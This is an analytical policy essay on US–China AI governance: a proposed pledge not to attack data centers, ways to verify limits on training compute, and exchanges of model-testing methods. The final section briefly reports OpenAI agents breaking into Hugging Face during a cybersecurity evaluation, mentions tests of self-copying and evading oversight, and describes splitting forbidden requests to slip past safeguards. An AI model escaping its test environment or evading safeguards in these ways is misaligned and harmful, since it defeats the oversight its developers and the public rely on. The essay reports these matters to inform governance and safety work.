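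Data centers that serve both military and civilian users get little legal protection. If a center hosts both an army's targeting software and a hospital's records, the whole building can become a lawful target. An attacker must still avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, but governments disagree about which harm to count. The United States and Israel don't count damage to the civilian parts of a building if those parts can't be attacked separately, while the International Committee of the Red Cross does. On either view, an attacker must consider foreseeable deaths outside the building, such as those caused by a failure of medical services, but can ignore inconvenience to civilians.

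MAIM is hard to reconcile with these rules. A data center that trained a military model before a war is not a lawful target during it unless the center has some current or planned military use. A peacetime strike would first have to satisfy the UN Charter, which forbids force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war, but admit that few people yet see it as a grave escalation. They expect opinion to change as governments grasp the danger.

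### What has been proposed

A US–China pledge exists only in outline. The National Committee's Track II dialogue of October 2025 came closest to one when it recommended that neither country conduct cyberattacks on the other's AI data centers. The recommendation did not cover missile or drone attacks.

Mazarr's suggestion is broader but vaguer. He proposes that both countries make "formal commitments not to preempt the other's AI progress", which Washington could adopt as official doctrine and support by being transparent about its forces. He concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for such promises to solve the problem, and sees them as a baseline for other measures.

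His wording would need revision before anyone signed it. Chinese officials could argue that American chip controls "preempt" China's progress, and the pledge would become another way to argue about trade. A promise not to attack certain data centers would be easier to interpret than a promise not to interfere with progress.

### Three precedents

In the 1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. On 31 December 1988 the two countries agreed not to take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the covered sites every 1 January since 1992. The lists include coordinates but do not separate civilian sites from military ones.

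The exchanges continued through the Kargil war of 1999 and the military standoff of 2001–2002. During four days of fighting in May 2025, rumors spread that India had struck a nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. The Indian air force denied them. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time*, which evaluates the agreement after 33 years, describes its legacy as enduring, though Dalton (2017), in *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility “Non-Attack” Agreement*, thought the agreement needed updating.

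The India–Pakistan agreement not to attack nuclear facilities may get too much credit for restraint. An attack on a reactor could spread radioactive material across the border and lead to nuclear retaliation, so both countries had strong reasons to hold back anyway. An attack on a data center would not release radiation, so the US and China would lack one of those reasons. The agreement also depends on each country listing its facilities honestly, and each reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. But exchanging lists every year takes little effort, and a refusal to take part would be an early sign of trouble.

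In Beijing in June 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that the United States and China would not target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other. China had wanted a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but the United States rejected it. Neither side could see where the other's missiles were aimed, and American crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The promise was a friendly gesture, but it gave neither government any evidence about the other's plans.

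For cyberattacks, a promise not to target data centers would be slightly easier to check, because victims sometimes find code that intruders have planted in their networks. In 2015 a UN group of experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed that states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure in violation of international law. The General Assembly endorsed their report that December. This norm does not explicitly cover planting code that has yet to cause damage. It is also voluntary, and each country decides which of its infrastructure is critical.

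Since 2023, American officials have accused a Chinese hacking group, Volt Typhoon, of hiding in US power, water and transport networks so that China could disrupt them in a war. China denies this. Even if the accusation is true, China could argue that the hackers damaged nothing and so did not violate the norm.

### Writing the pledge

A pledge that covers only cyberattacks could backfire. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would rest entirely on the threat of missile attack and be dangerously unstable. A credible pledge not to use cyberattacks would have much the same effect, because it would leave countries with the deadlier option of physical attack.

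A ban on physical attacks alone would be safer but would leave a large gap. According to War on the Rocks, Ukrainian hackers destroyed 300 terabytes of data at a Russian data center in April 2024 and disrupted aerospace, oil and telecommunications companies as well as the Russian military. Hackers might also wreck chips by turning off their cooling. It therefore makes more sense to forbid results, such as destroying equipment or shutting down a site, whatever the method. This pledge would still allow spying. It would also allow subtle interference with a training run, because the owner might never be able to tell it from an ordinary bug.

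Neither military would promise to spare a data center being used to direct missiles at its ships. But a pledge limited to "peacetime" might not cover the most important case, a first strike, because the attacker could say that the strike had begun a war. A pledge not to attack data centers unless the other side had already used armed force would cover that case. In a conflict over Taiwan, however, that pledge might lapse within hours.

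The pledge could cover every data center or only those on an agreed list. A pledge covering every data center would include thousands of small server rooms, and an attacker could claim not to have known what was inside. A list would remove that excuse. The largest campuses are already visible from space, so listing them would reveal little to a rival. Secret sites would stay off the list, and the pledge should say that leaving a site off does not permit attacks on it. The list would need far less detail than the declarations required to check how much computing power a country uses.

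A promise not to strike first can ignore the distinction between military and civilian users, as the Indian and Pakistani lists do. The distinction matters once a war begins and the pledge lapses. Each government can prepare by moving military work out of shared buildings, as the law already requires where feasible. South Korea built a separate defense data center, so civilian services were unaffected when North Korea attacked it in 2017. Separation costs money, though, and may deprive a military of the best commercial chips.

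A short draft could read as follows. It is an illustration and comes from neither government.

> 1. Neither government will be the first to destroy or shut down a listed data center on the other's territory, by any means, or help anyone else to do so.
> 2. The promise also covers power, cooling and communications equipment that mainly serves a listed site.
> 3. The governments will exchange lists with coordinates every January. They may list sites with military customers. Leaving a site off the list does not permit an attack on it.
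> 4. A government is no longer bound by the promise if the other uses armed force against its country or forces. Otherwise, either government may withdraw after 30 days' notice.

The draft leaves out sites in other countries, so it would not have covered those in the Gulf. Adding them would protect American companies there and the data centers that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia, but the host governments would want to be involved in the decision.

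### What the pledge would give up

If each side believes the pledge, neither has to fear that the other is about to destroy its computing power, which removes one reason to strike first. But a government racing for superintelligence would also have less reason to fear an attack.

The race model described earlier can show the trade-off. Under the four-year agreement, restraint yields 12, and cheating yields 14 if the rival discovers it after three years. Suppose that sabotage reduces its victim's payoff by 4.

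| Situation | Restraint yields | Cheating yields |
|---|---|---|
| No threat of sabotage | 12 | 14 |
| A cheater has a 75 percent chance of being sabotaged | 12 | 11 |
| The same, but an honest side has a 25 percent chance of being sabotaged by mistake | 11 | 11 |
| A believed pledge cuts the cheater's chance to 25 percent | 12 | 13 |

In the second row, the threat saves an agreement that would otherwise fail. In the last row, the pledge removes the threat, and the agreement fails. The third row quantifies Arnold's objection that if rivals often sabotage the wrong projects, being honest is no longer better than cheating, so the threat can't save the agreement even without a pledge.

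A supporter of MAIM could object that the pledge would not stop Chinese leaders from attacking an American company's data centers if they believed it was weeks away from superintelligence. By then, the pledge might have discouraged the two governments from discussing which projects would provoke a response, so the Chinese leaders would have to improvise. The supporter could add that the pledge would protect whichever country was ahead, letting it keep racing while the other was bound not to attack.

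Defenders of a pledge can answer that the threat to bomb data centers restrains very little. If Mazarr is right that neither country could destroy enough data centers, a country determined to race would continue anyway. The threat might even speed up the race, because a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so there may never be a moment when an attack makes sense.

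The defenders have the better case on bombing, but their case is weaker on quiet sabotage, which is a more believable threat and less likely to start a war. The draft therefore leaves the lower part of the MAIM ladder in place. Hendrycks and Khoja might object that mild sabotage works as a warning only if something worse could follow. The withdrawal clause partly addresses that objection, since a government alarmed by its rival's project could publicly give notice, and both would then have a month to negotiate. If superintelligence takes months or years to emerge from recursion, as they expect, a month's notice is acceptable. If it takes days, a month is too long, though a government might also struggle to detect the project and organize an attack within days.

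Giving notice could cause alarm, because the other side might read it as a countdown to an attack. The governments should therefore agree that senior officials will meet as soon as either side gives notice.

### Applying the stability test

The pledge would work by lowering each government's estimate of the chance that the other will attack its data centers. In the crisis model, a drop from 0.65 to 0.5 would be enough to stop a first strike. But a signature alone should change the estimate very little, and each military's actions would be better evidence. If the Pentagon signed the pledge and then rehearsed strikes on Chinese data centers, Beijing would be right to ignore the signature.

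Both countries can also make the pledge less tempting to break by backing up their data and spreading out their computing power. Just Security notes that destroying one center gains an attacker little if others hold copies of the same data. Similarly, if a country divides its computing power equally among ten campuses, an attack that destroys one eliminates only a tenth of it. Companies build huge campuses partly because chips train a model more efficiently when they are close together, so governments may have to pay them to spread out.

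A missile strike on a data center would be obvious within minutes. A cyberattack that shut one down would be noticeable too, but investigators might need weeks to identify the attacker, and the incident channel could help only if the other government was willing to talk. A violator might delay its rival's AI program by months, a large advantage if both governments think the race is close. The pledge is therefore most likely to hold when neither side expects a breakthrough soon.

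A pledge not to attack data centers could either slow the arms race or speed it up. It would remove one reason to hurry, the fear of being bombed before finishing, but also one reason to hold back, the fear of provoking an attack. The net effect depends on how much the threat of attack restrains AI developers today. There is little sign that it does, since companies in both countries are building as fast as they can, so the pledge would probably remove little restraint now. That could change if governments began to threaten particular projects and developers slowed down in response.

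## Verifying how computing power is used

An attack on a data center is obvious, but a data center training a forbidden model looks from outside just like one answering customers' questions. This is a problem for any agreement to slow AI development because, as *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) points out, restraint makes sense for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is holding back too.

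### What there is to check

Most proposals would check chips, because advanced AI chips come from a few factories, fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity, while anyone can copy an algorithm. The information inspectors need about the chips depends on the rule they are enforcing.

| Rule | What inspectors need to know |
|---|---|
| Each side declares its large data centers | How many chips there are, of what type, and where |
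| No training run above a set size | The same, plus how many operations each run used |
| Existing models may serve customers, but nobody trains new ones | The same, plus what kind of work the chips are doing |
| New models must pass agreed tests before wide release | The same, plus which model is running and how it scored |

A cap or ban on training can't work without a declaration, so a government that might want a cap in five years has a reason to start preparing one now.

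*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, looks for verification methods that would work even against a government determined to cheat, provided the cheating involves thousands of chips over several months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of agreement governments could check. It concludes that nobody can yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but that about five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to check even then.

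Verification has four steps: declaring the sites and chips, confirming the count, checking how the chips are used, and looking for undeclared sites.

### A training run in numbers

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the company needs about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice, that takes about 320,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips draw about 450 megawatts, nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

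This run would use about twice as much computing power as the one that trained xAI's Grok 4, which the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Newer models may well have used more, but developers rarely publish the figures.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which China has 1.12 million. If China's chips were as fast as the ones in the example, the run would occupy 29 percent of them for three months. American companies own many times more chips, so the same run would take a much smaller share of theirs and be harder to spot among their other work.

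Whether anyone can verify a limit on the size of AI training runs depends largely on where the limit is set. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed size. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴.

| Limit (operations) | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
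| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

A satellite can easily detect a 450-megawatt site, but a 0.45-megawatt one could fit inside an ordinary office building, so the strictest limits are the hardest to enforce. A company can also use fewer chips by training for longer. If it were willing to spend a year on the 10²⁷-operation run, it would need only about 79,000.

### Declaring sites and chips

Verification by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) begins when governments declare their nuclear material. Inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's methods as a possible model for AI governance.

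A first exchange between Washington and Beijing could cover every data center above 10 megawatts, because satellites can find sites of that size without anyone's help. For each site, the two governments might list:

- its location and operator
- its total computing capacity
- its maximum power supply
- the capacity its operator plans to add in the next year
- whether any part of it does military or intelligence work, without details

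The capacity figures would be more sensitive than the locations. Disclosing capacity would reveal weakness if a government owned fewer chips than its rival believed, and would cause alarm if it owned more.

### Confirming the count

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate ten checks that could be in use within about a year. They wrote mainly for the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, but expect the methods to help with future international agreements too. Five of the ten checks relate most directly to where chips are.

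| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | In use now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit and check serial numbers | High | High | Yes |
| Inspectors watch by video | Medium | Mostly during setup | To some extent |
| The owner must return a randomly chosen chip at short notice | High | Moderate | No |
| Trusted servers time how fast a chip replies | High | Low | No |
| Auditors trace shipping documents | Low | Low | To some extent |

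The timing method relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a signal makes the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip said to be in Malaysia within two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometers away, so it isn't in China. The chip also has to prove its identity with a built-in digital key. This method works only on chips that are switched on, and it cannot reveal undeclared chips.

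Inspectors can be deceived during visits too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly put dummy servers with copied labels in place of machines that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment runs. They suggest using the timing method continuously, video checks periodically, and visits where something looks wrong.

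Their ratings mostly concern companies and smugglers. A government could cheat more effectively because it controls customs records and site guards. The United States can make checks a condition of selling chips abroad, but an agreement with China would have to work in both directions, with Chinese inspectors also counting chips in the United States.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the specialized memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data center. They would also have to cover China's own chip factories, where Beijing is unlikely to welcome them. Starting early is important because chips sold before tracking begins may be impossible to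 find later.

### Checking the work without reading it

A full count doesn't show what the chips are doing. The simplest way to find out would be to let foreign inspectors read the code and inspect the models, but that would hand over the very secrets that companies and governments most want to keep. Researchers are therefore trying to build a system in which the owner commits to a record first and proves parts of it later:

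1. A device on the data center's cables computes a short code, called a hash, from all the data going in and out. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.
2. The owner keeps the full records and declares what the chips were doing.
3. The inspectors choose some periods at random.
4. The owner reruns the work from those periods in a small computing center that both sides have vetted. The inspectors learn only whether the results match the hashes.

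*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to do the recording. The recording provides evidence of what the chips computed, but someone still has to judge whether the rules allowed it. The vetted computing center resembles what Harack and colleagues call a mutually verified data center, which could be located on neutral ground.

Inspectors can rerun a random sample of the declared periods instead of all of them. If 5 percent of the declared periods are false, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the false ones. If only 1 percent are false, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance.

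This assumes that a rerun reliably exposes a false record, which is not yet true. AI chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation, partly because they may add numbers in a different order. The test therefore has to allow small differences, which a cheat could try to exploit. Each side would also suspect the other of planting a back door in the recording device.

Baker and colleagues would combine several methods so that one can catch what another misses. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work alone:

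| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Keep a log of the chip's work | Both sides must trust the chip's maker, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Record data moving between chips | Nobody has fully solved how to analyze the recordings |
| Power meters and other sensors | Compare electricity use with declared work | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
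| Whistleblower programs | Protect and reward staff who report violations | The staff may be loyal, or few may know |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent stories | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spy on the other side's program | The evidence is hard to show to anyone else |

The layers that depend on people need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint paper by Chinese, American and other researchers, still describes the methods as varying in maturity and calls for more testing.

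Power monitoring can leave a large amount of computing unaccounted for. If inspectors can estimate a 450-megawatt site's expected consumption only to within 5 percent, about 22 megawatts could go unexplained. That is enough to run 16,000 chips, which could perform 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Sensors alone might therefore confirm compliance with a limit of 10²⁷ operations at that site, but not with a limit of 10²⁵.

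### Looking for undeclared sites

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found nothing seriously wrong. Iraq was running a secret weapons program at the time, partly in other buildings at a site the inspectors visited. Watching the declared sites more closely would not have been enough.

Baker and colleagues explain that a government wanting to cheat will pick the route it thinks inspectors are least likely to notice. If a system catches 95 percent of cheating at declared sites but only 30 percent at hidden ones, its real detection rate is 30 percent.

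Koopmanschap and Barten consider the search for hidden sites the weakest part of verification. Satellites can reliably detect data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, largely because big data centers need distinctive cooling equipment. In one researcher's test, software for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

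Public records leave the location of most chips uncertain. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to a particular company, but identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Those chips are probably spread among many ordinary owners, but anyone who had them all in one place could complete the 10²⁷ run in about a month.

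### How the signal fades

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability. If, for illustration, the number fell by two thirds every year, a model that needs 320,000 chips today would need about 4,000 after four years, and its data center would draw less than 6 megawatts. The agreement would have to lower its limit each year to keep up, and each lower limit would be harder to check.

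One response is to restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored chips to check that it doesn't use new methods. This would keep violators from using the biggest data centers, but the paper acknowledges that it could not stop researchers from developing new algorithms at a small secret site and using them there.

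A violator could also scatter the chips, splitting the 450-megawatt run across fifty 9-megawatt sites, each too small for satellites to detect reliably. Slower connections between the sites would make training less efficient, and fifty sites would need more staff, any of whom might reveal the violation. Harack and colleagues nevertheless assume that the efficiency loss will be small, so that their proposals still work if it is.

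Heavy use of computing power after the initial training may be the hardest of these problems. Developers improve a finished model by having it attempt many problems and learn from the results, and they can also get better answers by letting it work on a question for longer. Much of this work is generating text, which chips also do when serving customers. A cap on the initial run would not cover it, and it would be hard to distinguish from customer use with a power meter. One of the four proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* therefore has a separate limit for training after the initial run.

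Another option is to limit how a company divides its computing power. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, give the example of a rule that would reserve 80 percent for customers and leave 20 percent for research and development. Inspectors would still need to distinguish real customers from the company querying its own model.

### Plan A

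In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Kokotajlo, published the most detailed proposal for a verified US–China slowdown. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The training pause, due by 2029, would be temporary and would give the industry time to make development safer, according to Semafor.

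*Introducing Plan A* proposes that each side declare its chips and move almost all of them into monitored data centers, called white sites. Auditors there would make sure that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment, and auditors in chip factories would check that new chips went to these sites. According to the paper, the United States could then be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were under inspection, and China would have similar confidence about American chips.

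On today's estimate of China's stock, the remaining 1.5 percent is about 17,000 chips, enough for about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That would be a twentieth of the 10²⁷ run, so the plan could catch the largest violations. But if the United States had ten times as many chips, the same percentage would leave 170,000 of them uninspected. Beijing should therefore ask for a limit on the number of uninspected chips, because an equal percentage would give it much weaker assurance than it would give Washington.

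A country that keeps its chips can also resume training quickly. If China left the agreement and put all 1.12 million chips to work, it could finish the 10²⁷ run in about 26 days. The United States might need only a few days. The plan tries to make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous by ensuring that new chips could be destroyed. Each country might hold an off-switch for the other's chips, or build its new data centers in third countries. But off-switches would create a new danger in a crisis, because each government might want to use its switch before its rival did.

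The plan also depends on verification devices that aren't finished yet. Rodriguez and Cox list them among the things engineers still need to build. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, arguing that Chinese progress largely follows American progress. This approach wouldn't require waiting for inspectors. But if Chinese companies could keep advancing on their own, American restraint would give them time to catch up.

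### The pacing proposals

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, asked for much less. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Fortune (2026), the letter states that the world lacks such tools, which fits what the technical studies found a year earlier.

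This request is easier to grant than a pause, because developing a network tap doesn't commit anyone to installing it. The tap would also help with a problem among the companies themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind.

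In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and those countries' governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to making any commitment verifiable, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

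The evaluators could reassure Washington, but Beijing would have little reason to trust an American organization's report on an American company. The evaluators might still be useful to an agreement if both countries had them, because an inspector from the other side could start by checking their records.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation that would include testing, embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast AI systems can build their successors. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls in place, and he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), he said in December that he would support a pause if it was verifiable and included China. The two positions are compatible if he thinks nobody could verify such a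 pause today.

Beijing has objected to the export controls. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked the September essay, which urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, a position that better inspections wouldn't change.

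### Is there an equivalent of naval tonnage?

R Street argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, which the Washington Naval Treaty limited. Counting a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, reveals little about its abilities. R Street adds that an AI research program obeying a treaty would look the same as one breaking it.

R Street is right about parameters, but the main proposals count chips and operations. Tonnage was also less dependable than it sounds, because the naval treaties had no inspectors and governments sometimes understated the weight of their ships. Japan announced its *Mogami*-class cruisers of the 1930s at 8,500 tons each, but they were much heavier. A count of chips in a known building should be more trustworthy than those declared weights if inspectors can check it.

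A better objection is that the same number of computing operations trains a better model every year, whereas a ton of battleship was worth about as much in 1930 as in 1922. Negotiators would have to keep revising the limit, and either side could use a revision as an excuse to leave the agreement.

After several years of preparation, the US and Chinese governments could probably verify that neither was training a model on hundreds of thousands of chips. They probably couldn't verify compliance with a limit that could be broken with a few hundred chips, or with a ban on developing better algorithms.

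### Why Beijing might refuse inspectors

Kimmel notes that China hesitates to offer the transparency that arms control depends on, even for older kinds of weapons. It has practical reasons to be wary of chip inspections, since the inspectors would come from a country that is trying to limit its chip supply. Declaring each chip's model and serial number might also expose the suppliers who sold China chips in violation of American export controls.

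Drafters could reduce this problem by asking for a site's total computing capacity but not the origin of its chips. The two governments could also agree not to use declarations or inspection findings to enforce export controls. Washington would dislike this promise because it would mean overlooking evidence of smuggling, but without it Beijing would have a strong reason not to declare smuggled chips.

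China accepts some foreign inspections. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors visit its chemical plants. Those inspectors work for an organization that includes most of the world's countries and applies the same rules to every member. A US–China system would also need to treat both sides equally. For example, each side could have the right to the same number of visits, and engineers from both countries could design the monitoring devices together. Shih and colleagues call for research of this kind that both sides can trust.

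American companies would object too, since an inspector might pass their secrets to a competitor. Each country could start with a trial at one ordinary commercial data center, using an old model whose secrets no longer matter. Engineers from the other side would try to fool the verification equipment, and the two governments would learn which methods fail before relying on them for anything important.

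### Applying the stability test

Declarations and inspections mainly affect arms-race stability by changing, over months or years, what planners believe about the rival's computing power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that trusted and confidential checks could help prevent an AI arms race from escalating. Such checks would help most if each side currently overestimates the other. But a declaration showing that the rival was further ahead than anyone had thought could speed up the race.

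A cap or pause would need stronger verification, because a violator might gain a decisive lead. In the race model, a one-year agreement holds only if the rival discovers cheating within six months. The 90-day run would be finished by then. Whistleblowers and spies are already available, but they may take years to reveal a violation, or may never reveal it. The taps and sensors that might expose a false declaration within days aren't ready. If both governments expect a breakthrough within a year or two, they can't yet rely on verification to make a training pause hold.

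The effects on crisis stability are smaller and could be good or bad. A leader who hears a rumor that the rival is weeks from superintelligence might be less inclined to attack if monitoring showed no unusual training. But in a bad enough crisis, the rival might send the inspectors home, and their departure would look like preparation for something worse. An agreement should therefore set a date for inspectors to return if they leave and keep the automatic devices recording while they are away.

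The two governments could exchange declarations of their largest computing sites without waiting for any of this technology. Satellite images can already show whether those sites exist, and neither side would have to stop any AI training.

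## Exchanging test methods and warnings about misuse

Counting chips shows how large a model a country could train, but finding out what the finished model can do requires testing. Officials in both countries readily discuss testing and keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. Discussing these subjects doesn't require either government to give up a weapon or admit inspectors.

### What the governments have done so far

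After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent announced a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors, but China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only a dialogue (MacCarthy and Schonander). Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two governments had signed nothing by 19 September. Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, but Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on the subject. In the text they published later that week, the governments promised to exchange views on "risks and benefits" but did not mention tests or non-state actors.

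Bessent added testing to the agenda in his speech of 10 November. The Straits Times quoted him as expecting an exchange of best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The two sides had already agreed on the incident channel, but Bessent only expected the exchange.

The reports from Shenzhen nine days later don't mention a testing exchange. Bessent did bring up "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report published by bdnews24.com, but as a defense he recommended that American labs stay ahead. No public record up to 5 December shows that the governments have exchanged a test method or written the protocol.

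Beijing may want to settle definitions first. After the September summit, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, reported that time had been short and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the China–US AI dialogue in November cover?") puts a shared system for classifying AI risks first on its list of topics. The two sides would decide what counts as a "major risk" and which kinds of model behavior amount to a serious loss of control.

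### What a useful exchange would contain

Agreeing on definitions is a sensible first step, because definitions determine what a test measures. A government that treats dangerous chemistry as forbidden content will count how often a model answers forbidden questions, while one that worries about weapons will measure whether the answers help someone make one. A model could do badly on the first test while giving useless advice, or pass it while helping with a dangerous step that looks innocent.

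**Test designs.** For biological misuse, testers can measure how much a model adds to what people could do anyway. They might recruit 40 volunteers with some training in biology, give them all internet access and give half of them the model as well. The volunteers would then attempt harmless work that needs similar skills to the dangerous kind. If 4 of the 20 without the model succeed and 11 of the 20 with it, the model has made a large difference. (These numbers and those below are illustrations.)

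To test a model for cyber misuse, testers can build a closed copy of a company's network, plant weaknesses in it and see how far the model gets. These tests need strong isolation, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Isolation methods would be a good early subject for US–China exchanges, because each country is safer if the other's agents can't escape their tests.

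A useful summary of test results would give the number of attempts, the tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on, because a score is hard to interpret without them. For example, a model that breaks into a test network on 10 percent of attempts has about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. One country could truthfully report this model as weak and the other as dangerous. The result could simply be "below", "near" or "above" an agreed threshold, with a note on how the developer responded.

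Warnings would cover patterns of misuse that developers or police have noticed. Urgent notices would go through the incident channel. For example, criminals might get past a model's safeguards by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. A warning could describe the pattern, list the models it worked on and explain how other developers can find it in their logs. Warnings that name a group are more sensitive, since the sender may expose an informant and the recipient may disagree that the group is criminal.

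### What is safe to share

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), an IAPS study, sorts discussion topics by two dangers. One is proliferation, meaning the spread of knowledge about how to build systems with greater offensive or dual-use abilities. The other is revealing how capable a government's systems already are, against its wishes. Guest and Williams wrote for private experts, but officials face the same dangers.

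| Subject | Safer example | Riskier example |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | Lessons from hiring outside testers | Details of an audit that expose a model's design or training data |
| Regulation | Whether one regulator works better than several | Which dangers are most urgent, judged from unreleased models |
| Keeping models from third parties | When researchers should hold back a publication | How a company protects its model weights |
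| Safety research | Detecting when a model behaves abnormally | Better use of human feedback, which also makes models more useful |
| Tests | Whether a model can copy itself to a server outside its developer's control | Whether a model can help build a biological weapon |

Discussing even a safe subject can reveal sensitive information. If an American expert mentions that a company has begun testing for a particular dangerous capability, Chinese listeners may infer that its newest model is close to having it. They could draw the same conclusion if the company suddenly tightened its security. Delegations should agree beforehand on what they will reveal, and work from published research where they can.

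The last row of the table presents a problem for the governments. A protocol against terrorists and criminals is mostly about attacks, but Guest and Williams consider tests of whether a model can help with an attack less safe to share than tests of whether it can evade human oversight.

### Does a test show how to build the ability?

To avoid underestimating how dangerous a model can be, testers often try to make it better at a harmful task with carefully written prompts or extra training. Guest and Williams point out that a government that shares these methods may teach its rival how to acquire that ability. A rival would have much less use for a model that escapes its operators' control, but tests of whether a model can act independently could still help someone build better agents for any purpose.

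Some parts of a test are riskier to share than others. Knowing that American testers compare two groups of volunteers does not teach anyone how to grow a pathogen, but an answer key might, because it lists the correct steps. An automatically scored cyber test is also risky to share, since a developer could train a model on it until the model succeeds.

Biology and cyber tests also differ in who is likely to benefit from them. A leaked biology test might add little to what a government's own specialists know, but it could help a terrorist group a great deal. With a cyber test, the bigger worry is the other government, which has hackers ready to use what it learns. Guest and Williams add that a government may prefer a rival that can't measure its own offensive abilities, because the rival would then find it harder to plan around them. They leave open whether sharing would be worthwhile if a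 rival seemed likely to cause an accident and unlikely to attack.

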